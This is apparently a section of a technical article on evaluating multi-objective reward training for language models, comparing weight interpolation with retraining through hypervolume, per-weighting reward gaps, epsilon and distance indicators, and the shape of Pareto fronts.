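The ranking is even more sensitive to the reference point when the sets have different extremes. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives two sets, for objectives to be minimised, whose hypervolumes are 44 and 40 with the reference point (11, 9) but 48 and 49 with (10, 11). Suppose the retrained set also includes a run that over-optimised reward 1 and scored (1.0, 0.05). It is slightly better than the endpoint policy on reward 1 but almost worthless on reward 2, so hardly anyone would use it. With the reference point at (0, 0), it adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and interpolation still leads. With (−1, −1), it adds 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.105, which puts retraining ahead by 3.515 to 3.4325. The farther away the reference point is, the more the result depends on the highest single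 score on each reward and the less it depends on the middle of the front.

A common rule places the reference point slightly below the observed scores. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) pools the fronts of all the methods, takes the lowest value of each objective and subtracts a tenth of the range. For the example this gives 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24, the third row of the table. Every policy then counts, and the reference point stays fairly close to the scores. But a new method with one very low score moves the reference point for every method, so hypervolumes from an earlier version of the same study can't be compared with the new ones. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) points out that the rule also works less well when methods differ greatly in quality, and bases its reference point on randomly sampled solutions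 instead. For language models, a fixed point chosen before training, somewhat below the starting model's scores, would serve the same purpose, provided it also lies below the endpoint policies' scores.

Karouzos and Aletras use a fixed reference point far below their policies' scores. They convert each helpfulness and harmlessness score s to (s + 9)/18 and measure hypervolume from (0, 0), which corresponds to raw scores of −9. Their nine-billion-parameter policies score around 5 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness. Most of the measured area therefore lies far below these scores, and the untrained model already has a hypervolume of 0.685. Differences between trained sets can appear only in the small area that remains.

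Multiplying a reward by a constant multiplies every set's hypervolume by that constant, and adding a constant changes nothing if the reference point moves with it, so neither conversion changes the ranking. A curved conversion, such as a logistic function that turns scores into probabilities, can change the ranking because it stretches some parts of the plot and squeezes others. If the curve is steep around 0.67, it pulls 0.65 and 0.70 far apart, which can be enough to put the retrained set ahead. Scaling also matters when a paper averages hypervolumes over several tasks, since a task with larger numbers has more influence on the average.

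### Noise and the order of the settings

Measurement errors inflate a hypervolume just as they inflate the score of a λ chosen on the test prompts, because the policies that happened to score best form the edge of the dominated region. If eleven policies all have true scores of (0.6, 0.6), the correct hypervolume is 0.36. When each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the measured hypervolume averages about 0.40, compared with about 0.39 for five such policies. The inflation is again smaller when neighbouring policies have similar errors, but noise generally inflates the hypervolume of a larger set more.

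Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of error. The hypervolume of scores between 0 and 1 can be wrong by no more than the sum of the errors in all the individual scores. For J rewards, K policies and a random sample of B examples, this leads to a bound of

JK · √( log(JK/δ) / 2B ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. They derived it for small training batches, and it is far too loose to serve as an error bar. Two rewards, eleven policies, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 give 1.2, when the hypervolume itself cannot exceed 1. The bound does correctly suggest that more policies leave more room for error.

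A paired bootstrap over prompts gives a more useful interval for the difference between two hypervolumes. Resampling adds noise to already noisy scores, so the average hypervolume across the draws tends to be higher than the original. The size of that increase is a rough estimate of how much noise inflated the original hypervolume. Choosing a few policies per method on validation prompts and computing the hypervolume only from their test scores reduces this inflation.

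Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which setting produced which point. Suppose the five interpolated policies come from λ₁ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the expected order, and a user with reward weighting μ receives the policy with λ = μ. The average weighted reward over the five matching weightings is 0.78. If the labels are reversed, so that a user who cares only about reward 1 receives the policy at (0.3, 0.9), the average falls to 0.48 but the hypervolume is still 0.6325.

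An experiment by Karouzos and Aletras shows that a model can score nearly as high on hypervolume even when changing its adapter mixture has little effect. Their method trains two adapters together while varying both the adapter mixture and the reward weighting. In a control version, they fixed both at equal weights during training, then evaluated eleven mixtures as usual. Changing the mixture moved helpfulness by only 0.12 and harmlessness by 0.17, compared with 1.93 and 1.98 for the full method. Yet the control's hypervolume was 0.820, close to the full method's 0.874 and higher than in either version that varied only the mixture or only the weighting. The paper avoids relying on hypervolume alone by also reporting the range of each score and the average weighted score at the requested setting.

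### One word for several quantities

Rame and colleagues use "hypervolume" for the area between the front and an optimal point, rather than the standard area between the front and a reference point, so lower is better. On news summaries, interpolation scores 0.367 and retraining 0.340, which is a narrow loss for interpolation that a reader used to the standard definition would take for a win. If the reference and optimal points are fixed and both calculations use the same stepped edge, the two areas add up to the rectangle between those points, so both conventions rank the methods in the same order. The rankings may differ if one paper draws steps and another joins the points on the front with lines.

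Other variants also reverse the direction, so lower is better. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* reports the logarithm of the shortfall from an ideal hypervolume. *Multi-objective optimization of energy consumption and execution time* (2023) subtracts each set's hypervolume from that of a reference set. It has no reference set, so it uses zero as the reference hypervolume, and its results are hypervolumes with a minus sign.

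A difference in what the axes measure is harder to spot. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train models to solve maths problems correctly and briefly, and compute a hypervolume for a single policy. They cut its answers off at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and plot accuracy against efficiency, defined as 1 minus the mean length divided by 8,192. On a set of competition problems, their starting model got 18.3%, 33.3% and 57.5% right at the three limits, with mean lengths of 1,971, 3,571 and 5,761 tokens. The three points together give a hypervolume of 0.2955, and the last one alone gives 0.1706. This hypervolume measures how one policy performs under different length limits. The reward weighting is the same at all three points, so the hypervolume doesn't measure how well a set of policies covers different preferences.

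Mukherjee and colleagues use hypervolume as a training objective to push several policies apart. Their axes are the policies' log-likelihoods on existing responses, weighted by reward and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This hypervolume may differ from one computed from the rewards of newly generated text. To evaluate the policies, they group 200 prompts into clusters and plot a point for each policy on each cluster, so some points may lie on the front because their prompts were easy.

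Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable, and those from different tasks in one paper often aren't either. Karouzos and Aletras rescale the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness but use raw proportions for maths, so hypervolumes of 0.74 on one task and 0.69 on the other don't show which set of policies is better.

### What to report beside it

Readers cannot correct for any of this unless the paper gives the details, and many papers leave them out. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), a review of a field that uses the measure heavily, counted 48 uses of hypervolume and could not establish the reference point for 23 of them. A comparison of interpolation with retraining should include:

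- the number of policies each method contributed, and how many of them no other policy in the same set dominates
- the hypervolume with equal numbers of policies at matching weightings, next to the one with all policies
- the hypervolume of the two endpoint policies alone, which shows how much of the total the methods share by design
- the reference point in raw reward units, and when it was chosen
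- any conversion of the scores, whether higher or lower is better, and whether the edge is stepped or joined
- an interval for the difference between the methods, from resampled prompts and, if the budget allows, from repeated training

Fang and colleagues compute the hypervolume separately for each of three runs and report the mean and standard deviation. This is better than pooling the runs, which would triple the number of points.

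The most useful addition is a table of every policy's scores with its λ or μ. The table takes a few lines for two rewards, and anyone can use it to recompute the hypervolume with another reference point or an equal number of policies from each method.

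## The reward gap at each weighting

A table of every policy's scores also allows a more direct comparison than hypervolume. Each user has one reward weighting and receives one policy. Someone who weights completeness and factuality equally gains nothing from a policy that excels at (0.9, 0.1), even though that policy increases the hypervolume. This user needs to know the reward gap at (½, ½), which is the retrained policy's weighted reward minus the interpolated policy's.

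### Two versions of the gap

Let μ·R(θ) stand for Σᵢ μᵢRᵢ(θ), the μ-weighted reward of the policy with weights θ, and let θ_μ be the retrained policy for μ. The gap depends on which interpolated policy the user receives. The direct version sets λ equal to μ:

G_direct(μ) = μ·R(θ_μ) − μ·R(Σᵢ μᵢθᵢ).

The chosen version uses the coefficients λ* that gave the highest μ-weighted reward on validation prompts:

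G_chosen(μ) = μ·R(θ_μ) − μ·R(Σᵢ λ*ᵢθᵢ).

A positive gap means that the retrained policy gets a higher reward. The direct gap includes both the reward lost by averaging weights and any reward lost by setting λ = μ when another λ would serve the user better. The chosen gap excludes the second loss, to the extent that validation prompts can identify the best λ. It is therefore the one to use for testing the coverage claim, which requires only that some λ does as well as retraining. Subtracting the chosen gap from the direct gap gives the reward lost by setting λ = μ.

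Choosing λ takes little extra work, because a developer who has scored eleven interpolated policies on the validation prompts can calculate the best λ for every μ from those eleven pairs of scores. The benchmark should allow the same choice among retrained policies. Rame and colleagues select the policy with the highest validation reward for the user under both methods, so a better policy trained for a nearby weighting can replace a retrained policy that missed its optimum.

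Here are the gaps for the three retrained and five interpolated policies from the hypervolume example. The interpolated policies have λ₁ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each user of the retrained set gets the best of its three policies.

| μ | Retrained | Interpolated, λ = μ | Interpolated, best λ | Direct gap | Chosen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0 |
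| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.84 | not in the set | 0.84 | – | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The chosen gap is zero at the weightings (0.75, 0.25) and (0.9, 0.1) because both sets contain the endpoint policy with rewards (0.9, 0.3), which is the best available policy at both weightings. These zeros are weak evidence for interpolation, since nobody retrained a policy for either weighting. If a policy retrained for (0.75, 0.25) had rewards of (0.85, 0.5), the gap there would be 0.0125.

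Because the weights sum to 1, the gap is in the same units as the rewards. If the evaluator has divided each reward by its standard deviation, a gap of 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation. Adding a constant to a reward does not change the gap, and the calculation uses no reference point.

### Averages over users

Papers usually average the weighted reward over many weightings instead of reporting it at each one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends measures of this kind because it is hard to tell from many others, including hypervolume, what a user gets. One such measure is the expected utility metric, a name used for two different quantities. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), each user gets the policy in the set that is best for that user's weighting, as in the chosen gap. In *On Preference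 Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each user gets the policy conditioned on that user's weighting, as in the direct gap. The second quantity is also called "mean inner product" in *PARM* (2025), which presents a method for steering a frozen language model, and "alignment" in the work of Karouzos and Aletras.

An average over all weightings can hide a larger gap at intermediate ones. In the example, the chosen gap is above zero only for μ₁ between ⅓ and ⅔. It peaks at 0.05, but its average over all weightings from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is 0.008. The average also depends on how users' weightings are assumed to be distributed. If they are spread evenly between μ₁ = 0.4 and 0.6, the average rises to 0.035.

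There is some reason to expect the largest gaps in the middle. At a corner weighting, both methods use the same endpoint policy, so the gap is zero. In between, the bound that Rame and colleagues derive from their quadratic model shows how the possible loss varies with μ. If κ is the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any direction, both rewards drop by Δ between the endpoint policies, and p = μ₁μ₂, the bound is

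Δ · p²(κ − 1)² / (p(κ − 1)² + κ).

For κ = 10, the reward gap falls from 17% of Δ at equal weights to 11% at (0.75, 0.25) and 4% at (0.9, 0.1). The average over all weightings is about 10%.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* reports the lowest weighted reward on its grid of weightings as well as the average. In the example, the lowest is 0.65 for interpolation and 0.70 for retraining. The paper also reports a "preference gap", the difference between a single method's highest and lowest weighted rewards across the grid. This gap does not compare the method with retraining, and the paper warns that it can be small simply because a policy ignores the weighting.

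Subtracting one method's average from the other's gives the average reward gap only if both averages cover the same weightings. Karouzos and Aletras average over eleven weightings for interpolation but five for retraining. The two corner weightings make up 40% of the five but only 18% of the eleven, and weighted rewards tend to be higher there because an endpoint policy needs to do well only on its own reward. On their maths task with the nine-billion-parameter model, interpolation has the higher hypervolume, but the retrained GDPO policies have the higher average, 0.7854 to 0.7835. If scores change linearly with the weighting, using five weightings instead of eleven adds about 0.011 to the retrained average, several times its lead of 0.0019.

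The same model's results for helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to attribute to the difference in grids. Interpolation again has the higher hypervolume, 0.7426 to 0.7409, while the GDPO policies have the higher average, 0.8611 to 0.8567. The grids would account for only about 0.002 of that 0.0044 gap, which leaves retraining slightly ahead for the average user. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether such a small lead would hold with another seed.

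### The expected-reward advantage

Rame and colleagues' own average compares interpolation with a varying number of retraining runs. They call it the expected reward advantage. For each μ it takes the best of eleven interpolated policies and subtracts the best of M retrained policies:

The reward gap at a weighting μ is the highest weighted reward μ·R(θ_λ) that any interpolated policy θ_λ achieves, minus the highest weighted reward μ·R among M retrained policies, averaged over sets of M. A(M) is the mean of this gap over the weightings μ.

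The outer mean gives every μ from (0, 1) to (1, 0) the same weight. The inner mean is taken over all ways of choosing M weightings from the grid of eleven. Unlike the reward gap, the advantage is positive when interpolation performs better.

In the example, which has three retrained and five interpolated policies, interpolation's advantage is 0.125 for M = 1, 0.019 for M = 2 and −0.008 for M = 3. The advantage falls because the interpolated policies stay the same while a larger retrained set offers more users a better policy. At M = 2, interpolation leads even though its midpoint policy is worse on both rewards than the retrained one. Most of that lead comes from retrained sets that pair the midpoint with only one endpoint, and so serve users at the other end badly. Against the set containing both endpoint policies, interpolation leads by only 0.008.

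The number of runs at which the advantage reaches zero is useful for planning because it estimates how many policies a developer would have to retrain to serve the average user as well as interpolation does. But it is a poor measure of how much reward is lost by averaging weights. Even if all eleven interpolated policies scored exactly the same as the retrained ones, the advantage would be positive for every M below eleven, as long as each policy was the best one for some users. The two sets are the same size only at M = 11. There is then only one retrained set to choose, and the advantage equals the average chosen gap with its sign reversed. A positive advantage at M = 11 would mean that interpolation did better on average than the full grid of retrained policies.

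### Epsilon and distance to the front

Two other measures compare the sets of scores directly, without assuming anything about users' weightings. *Revisiting Norm Optimization for Multi-Objective Black-Box Problems* (2018) describes the additive epsilon indicator as the smallest shift that brings every policy on a reference front within reach of the set under test. For rewards to be maximised, a set A and a reference set B, it is

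ε(A, B) = max over b in B, min over a in A, max over i, of (bᵢ − aᵢ).

For each retrained policy, we find the interpolated policy that comes closest to matching it on both rewards and record the larger of the two shortfalls. The indicator, ε, is the largest of these recorded values across all retrained policies. In the example, interpolation matches the two endpoint policies exactly and falls short of (0.7, 0.7) by 0.05 on each reward, so ε = 0.05.

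If an interpolated policy is within 0.05 of a retrained one on each reward, its weighted reward is also within 0.05, because the weights sum to 1. This limits the chosen gap at every μ, provided λ is the best one on the same prompts. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) notes that epsilon bounds the worst-case loss but does not measure the expected loss, and suggests averaging the shortfalls instead of taking the largest. In the example, that average is 0.017, about twice the actual average gap of 0.008.

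Reversing the roles of the two sets gives a larger number, 0.1, because the retrained set's nearest match to the interpolated policy at (0.8, 0.5) is (0.7, 0.7), which has 0.1 less of reward 1. This doesn't hurt any user who maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. It might hurt a user with a fixed requirement, such as one who needs at least 0.8 on reward 1 and then wants as much of reward 2 as possible.

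Epsilon needs no reference point. Unlike hypervolume, it improves with extra values of λ only if the new interpolated policies come closer to the worst-matched retrained policy. But it depends on a single policy, so one retrained policy with a lucky score can determine the result.

Distance measures average over the reference front. For example, *HEMO* (2026) defines inverted generational distance as the average straight-line distance from each reference policy to the nearest policy in the set being evaluated, so lower is better. When the true front is unknown, *HEMO* builds the reference front by pooling the policies of all the compared methods and keeping those that no other policy dominates.

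Pooling favours interpolation in the example. The pooled reference front contains the three retrained policies and the interpolated policies at (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5). The interpolated set contains four of these five policies, so its average distance is lower, at 0.014 compared with 0.089 for retraining. If only the retrained policies form the reference front, retraining's average distance is zero by construction and interpolation's is 0.024.

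A retrained reference front causes another problem when interpolation does better than retraining. An interpolated midpoint at (0.75, 0.75) would be as far from the reference point at (0.7, 0.7) as one at (0.65, 0.65), so the measure would score an improvement on both rewards as a loss. The variant IGD⁺ avoids this by counting only shortfalls. *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions* (2020) compares it with the original.

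### Choosing λ for a given μ

The difference between the direct and chosen gaps depends on how well λ = μ works. In 2023 Rame and colleagues tested this in image captioning, with BLEU1 and ROUGE as the rewards. BLEU1 measures how many of a caption's words also appear in human captions, and ROUGE measures how much of the human captions the model recovers. For every user weighting they tried, setting λ = μ and choosing λ on separate data both came close to the best available policy. This case was favourable because both rewards measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

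In their quadratic model, the match fails when one reward falls off more steeply than the other. The steepness is proportional to the drop in each reward from its own endpoint policy to the other one, which is easy to measure. With Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the two drops, the best mixture is

λ₁ = μ₁Δ₁ / (μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂).

At weightings between the corners, the best λ₁ equals μ₁ only if the two drops are the same. With equal reward weights and drops of 4 and 1, the best λ is (0.8, 0.2), and using (½, ½) instead loses 0.225 of weighted reward. The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors matter less. If both drops are 1, missing the best λ₁ by 0.1 loses 0.01.

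Multiplying a reward by four multiplies its drop by four, so arbitrary units can make the drops unequal. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation on the starting model's responses removes the units, but the drops may still differ because training might move an easy reward by three standard deviations and a hard one by half a standard deviation.

The sizes of the weight changes also matter. If one endpoint policy has moved three times as far from the start as the other, an equal average contains three times as much of the first change as of the second. The quadratic model leaves this out because it assumes that each endpoint policy has reached the optimum for its reward. The best λ can also differ from μ when the drops are equal. Both drops are 0.6 in the running example, but the best λ for μ = (0.75, 0.25) is (1, 0) because the invented front is flatter than the model predicts.

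*Bone Soups* (2025) trains the ingredients on mixtures of rewards and chooses λ by solving a linear equation. If the two ingredients have reward weightings (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), a user with μ = (0.65, 0.35) gets λ = (0.75, 0.25), because 0.75 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.25 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.65, 0.35). For ingredients trained on one reward each, the rule reduces to λ = μ, so it does not correct for unequal drops.

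Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, estimate μ from a user's choices between pairs of outputs and use the estimate as λ. They state that this is optimal only under the assumption that λ = μ maximises the user's weighted reward among all interpolated policies. In tests with language models as simulated users, policies based on 100 choices per user beat an equal average of all the endpoint policies in 91.7% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories. These results show that using an estimate of μ is better than ignoring μ, but not that λ = μ is the best choice. The simulated users often preferred outputs produced using maximum-likelihood estimates from the same choices. Those estimates are not pulled toward equal weights, so the best λ may have been more extreme than the estimate that Shen and colleagues used.

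*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss from setting λ = μ, up to 24.7% of the attainable utility on a summarisation task. But its comparison picks the best λ separately for each prompt, after seeing the rewards. A developer who picks one λ per user on validation prompts should expect to gain less. If decoding is random, the best of several responses would also score higher than a typical one even if λ had no effect.

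Both drops can be calculated from the endpoint policies' validation scores, so the formula gives a first guess at λ without any further generation. Scoring all eleven values on the grid then tests this guess. A finer grid near the best value can follow if the scores are still changing quickly there.

### Which measure answers which question

The chosen gap at weightings between the corners is the most direct evidence on whether interpolation can replace retraining, provided someone has retrained a policy at each of those weightings. The other measures capture different things, and in the example no single method does best on all of them.

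| Question | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What does a user lose if the developer sets λ = μ? | Direct gap at that μ | 0.025 at (0.75, 0.25) |
| Can any interpolated policy match retraining for this user? | Chosen gap at that μ | No at (½, ½), where it trails by 0.05 |
| What do users lose on average? | Mean chosen gap over a stated spread of μ | 0.008 if all weightings are equally common |
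| What is the most that any user can lose? | Largest chosen gap, with ε as an upper limit | 0.05 by both |
| How many retraining runs would serve the average user as well? | M at which the expected-reward advantage reaches zero | Three |
| Which set comes closer to every trade-off the other offers? | ε in both directions | Interpolation, 0.05 against 0.10 |
| Which set dominates more of the plot? | Hypervolume with a stated reference point | Interpolation, 0.6325 against 0.61 from (0, 0) |

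## Fronts that bend inward

In the examples so far, both methods' fronts bulge outward. A front can also have a dip, a stretch where its policies lie closer to the origin than a straight line drawn across it. Retraining on a weighted sum of rewards misses the policies in a dip, but interpolation can produce them, which raises its hypervolume. These policies may be worth little, because tossing a coin to choose between the endpoint policies can give higher rewards on average.

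### Convex or concave

Papers use opposite words for the same shape. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) minimises losses, and states that linear weighting finds only the "convex part" of a front and cannot handle a concave one. For losses, a front that linear weighting can find curves toward the origin, like the graph of a convex function. Negating the losses to get rewards turns the same curve into the graph of a concave function, which bulges away from the origin. Lu and colleagues maximise rewards but still call the reachable parts convex. That word fits the region under the curve, which is a convex set when the curve bulges outward.

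For rewards, the simplest convention is to name a front by the shape of its curve. A concave front lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, and a front that dips below such a line is non-concave. When a paper's wording is unclear, its plot will show which side of the line the policies are on.

### What a weighted sum can reach

In the plot below, A and C are the endpoint policies from the earlier examples, at (0.3, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.3). D is another policy, at (0.5, 0.5), and M is the midpoint of the chord between A and C.

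```
reward 2
0.9 |        A
0.8 |           .
0.7 |              .
0.6 |                 M
0.5 |              D     .
0.4 |                       .
0.3 |                          C
    +--+--+--+--+--+--+--+--+--+--+
    0    0.2   0.4   0.6   0.8   1.0   reward 1
```

Points with the same μ-weighted reward lie on a straight line with slope −μ₁/μ₂. Maximising the weighted sum means pushing this line outward until it touches the last attainable policy. With equal weights, the line runs parallel to the chord and touches A and C together, at a weighted reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for D. More weight on reward 1 makes the line steeper, so it touches C last, while more weight on reward 2 makes it touch A last. No weighting makes D the best choice, even though neither A nor C dominates it. A policy that maximises the weighted sum for some weighting is called *supported*, and Lee and colleagues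 note that their guarantee for linear weighting covers only the supported part of a front.

If only these three policies were attainable, eleven retraining runs on the usual grid would return A five times, C five times, and either A or C at equal weights. Real runs can also bunch together on a front without dips. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that runs with different weightings may end in similar local optima because each run proceeds separately.

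If interpolation produces D, the hypervolume from (0, 0) rises from 0.45 for the endpoint policies alone to 0.49. But no user with a linear preference benefits, because either A or C has a higher weighted reward than D at every μ. A developer who sets λ = μ might give D to the user with equal weights, who would lose 0.1 in weighted reward. D could still suit someone who needs at least 0.4 on both rewards from a single model.

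### The coin toss and the chord test

As the discussion of hypervolume mentioned, picking one of two policies at random for each prompt gives average scores on the line between them. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, propose the same kind of coin toss for networks that predict several quantities at once, as a way to fill dips without further training. If the developer uses θ₁ for a prompt with probability λ₁ and θ₂ otherwise, the expected score on every reward k is

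λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + λ₂Rₖ(θ₂).

Choosing between A and C with a fair coin toss for each prompt gives M, at (0.6, 0.6), which dominates D. Biased coins give the other points on the chord. The developer must store both policies but runs only one for each prompt.

If an interpolated policy lies below the chord and its scores fall between those of the endpoint policies, some coin toss beats it on both rewards. The connectivity hypothesis requires interpolation to do at least as well on each reward as a coin toss with the same λ, which is stricter than requiring it to lie above the chord. Suppose interpolating with λ = (½, ½) gives rewards of (0.75, 0.55). This policy violates the hypothesis because it scores lower than M on reward 2. But no coin toss dominates it, since one that also scores 0.75 on reward 1 gets only 0.45 on reward 2.

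The chord test needs no retraining and no actual coin tosses, which would only add noise. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ again be the drops in each reward between its own endpoint policy and the other one. At the weighting

μ = (Δ₂, Δ₁) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂),

the two endpoint policies have equal weighted rewards, and so does every coin toss between them. An interpolated policy lies above the chord if its weighted reward at this μ is higher. With drops of 4 and 1, for example, the test uses μ = (0.2, 0.8). A paired bootstrap over prompts gives the interval for the difference.

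The test is only informative if the rewards conflict enough to produce a long chord. Lee and colleagues measured this conflict before reinforcement learning by scoring the starting model's responses with both reward models. The rank correlation was about −0.65 between helpfulness and harmlessness, but only −0.19 between summary quality and faithfulness. When they replaced the summary reward model with another, even policies retrained for each weighting barely spread out. A dip in such a short front may be just noise.

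### Where dips come from

A coin toss can also choose between retrained policies. If every such mixture is allowed, the attainable scores fill the region under the outermost straight lines between policies, and the front is concave. Hu and colleagues conclude that linear weighting can then reach every point on the front. On a straight stretch, however, many points tie for the best score under the same weighting. Retraining may return either end of that stretch, and mixing the two ends by coin toss gives the points in between.

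A language model could reproduce the coin toss on its own, since it chooses words at random. Its next-word probabilities would be an average of the two policies' probabilities, with more weight on whichever policy was more likely to have produced the text so far. The true front therefore has no dips for a sufficiently flexible model, but dips can still appear in a benchmark in several ways.

- **Few policies.** A study evaluates a handful of trained models. With only A, C and D in the set, D is on the front even though M would dominate it.
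- **No mixing.** A developer may want to deploy a single model or give users consistent answers. Greedy decoding also removes the randomness that a model would need to imitate a coin toss.
- **Limited models and imperfect training.** A low-rank adapter may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies, and a run may stop before it finds one. Lee and colleagues call the assumption that a class of models contains all its mixtures "an idealization for any single parameterization".

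Hu and colleagues studied the effect of limited capacity in a two-layer linear network, where k tasks share a hidden layer of width q. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest loss at once, so there is no trade-off. If q is smaller, lowering one task's loss can raise another's. In the extreme case of q = 1, the attainable scores form 2ᵏ⁻¹ curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where several of them meet, which linear weighting cannot reach.

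One test used a dataset of robot-arm movements to fit 100,000 models, each with a random weighting and a hidden layer of width one, that predicted three torques. The results clustered near the corners of the front, where one task does best, and along some of its edges. Two methods that balance the tasks' gradients instead of fixing the weights found solutions in the middle, where the fixed weightings had found none.

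### Is linear weighting inherently limited?

Hu and colleagues conclude that linear weighting is "inherently incapable" of exploring the full front. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, cite this as a reason to replace linear weighting in language-model training. Lu and colleagues likewise say that fixed linear weights provably miss non-convex parts of the front. This is correct if the front has such parts, but it doesn't establish that the fronts of language models do.

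The result from the small networks is a poor guide for most benchmarks, which use two rewards. Hu and colleagues prove that for q = 1, linear weighting reaches the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no pair is negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, because flipping one prediction turns a negative correlation into a positive one. The front is then an arc of an ellipse that bulges outward. The condition can fail with three tasks, such as when all three pairs are negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues do not settle the question for non-linear networks. Even for linear networks, the limit disappears if a coin toss decides which network to use, as they also show.

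Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious for language models because random text generation makes the rewards a highly non-linear function of the model's weights. Such a function can make training harder, since a run may get stuck. But a policy's expected reward is linear in the probabilities it gives to responses, and choosing responses at random makes mixtures possible, so randomness is a reason to expect fewer dips.

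Their experiments don't show a dip either. One of their methods compares each new checkpoint with the best ones so far and increases the reward when the checkpoint adds hypervolume. With REINFORCE and half the weight on accuracy, this slightly improved all three of the fixed-weight averages given earlier, to 0.805 for accuracy, 827 tokens in length and 0.988 for clarity. If the new policies are better on every reward, they also have a higher weighted sum at the baseline's weighting, so the baseline had not reached the optimum for that weighting. A policy in a dip would instead have a lower weighted sum than at least one supported policy at every weighting.

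The method also leaves the proportions of the rewards unchanged. It multiplies the entire weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which mainly changes the size of the update. With GRPO, the factor should cancel out when training divides by the group's standard deviation.

Hu and colleagues also review studies of multi-task learning in which well-tuned linear weighting matched or beat more complicated methods. These findings and the coin-toss argument together suggest checking how well a linear baseline was tuned before attributing its poor results to the shape of the front.

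### Dips caused by the KL penalty

Even perfectly retrained policies can form a front that bends inward, because training at a fixed β maximises reward minus a KL penalty, while the plot shows only reward. Suppose a response can have two independent qualities, each present in 1% of the starting model's responses. Each quality has its own reward, which is 1 if the quality is present and 0 otherwise, and β = 1/6. The exact optima are as follows.

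| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | KL | Weighted reward minus β·KL at μ = (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint policy for reward 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 3.20 | −0.13 |
| Endpoint policy for reward 2 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 3.20 | −0.13 |
| Fair coin toss between them | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.66 | −0.04 |
| Retrained policy for (½, ½) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

The coin toss dominates the retrained policy in the reward plot, even though the retrained policy is optimal for the penalised objective. Halving the weight on a rare quality reduces its frequency by much more than half, so the retrained policy stays close to the starting policy. The weighted geometric mean of the endpoint policies' probabilities gives the same distribution as retraining. An interpolated policy that matched it perfectly would therefore tie with retraining but fail the chord test, because it would also fall below the chord.

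The front does not have to bend inward. In the three-summary example used to introduce the KL penalty, the exact optimum scores 1.23 on both rewards, while the coin toss scores 1.17. If the scores on the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, the retrained policies lie exactly on the chord.

One retrained policy can also dominate another at the same β. For example, suppose two rewards are normally distributed with variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and β = 1. Training on reward 1 alone raises rewards 1 and 2 by 4 and 1.6. Training on reward 2 alone raises them by only 1.6 and 1, because reward 2's smaller scale results in a quarter of the KL. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation removes the dominance in this case.

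Lee and colleagues measure the general effect as the highest weighted reward that any policy in the model class can reach, minus the weighted reward of the KL-penalised optimum. Lowering β reduces this shortfall, and comparing policies at equal KL is another remedy. Choosing at random between policies gives a mixture whose KL is never higher than their average KL, so if the policies are within a given KL limit, the mixture is too. The ideal front for any such limit is therefore concave.

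### Retraining without a fixed weighted sum

Several training methods can reach policies in a dip in the front, but the fairest retraining baseline trains for what users want. For users with linear preferences, that is still a weighted sum of the rewards. If the budget allows only a few runs, *Optimistic Linear Support* can choose the weightings one at a time, using the policies found so far. *SURF* (2026) describes this as a standard way to collect the policies that are best for at least one linear preference.

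Other users care most about the reward on which a policy does worst. Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point z,

maxᵢ μᵢ(zᵢ − Rᵢ).

With z = (1, 1) and equal weights, the value is 0.35 for A and C and 0.25 for D, so this method chooses D. It would choose M, at 0.20, if coin tosses were allowed. The weights have a different meaning here than in a sum, so comparing a Chebyshev policy with an interpolated one at the same μ would be misleading. The ideal point is also unknown in advance, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as input, estimates it during training. Among the methods it tested on strongly non-convex fronts, a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarisation achieved high hypervolume most reliably.

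The right baseline depends on whether the user cares about average scores or about each response. Suppose three summaries score (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.8) on two rewards. A coin toss between the first two averages (1, 1), which beats the third, but every summary it delivers scores 0 on one reward. If the user wants each summary to be passable, the coin toss is the wrong baseline, and a policy below the chord can be valuable. The baseline should instead be a policy trained on the lower of the two scores for each response, which is 0, 0 and 0.8 here. Training it is again reinforcement learning on a single reward.

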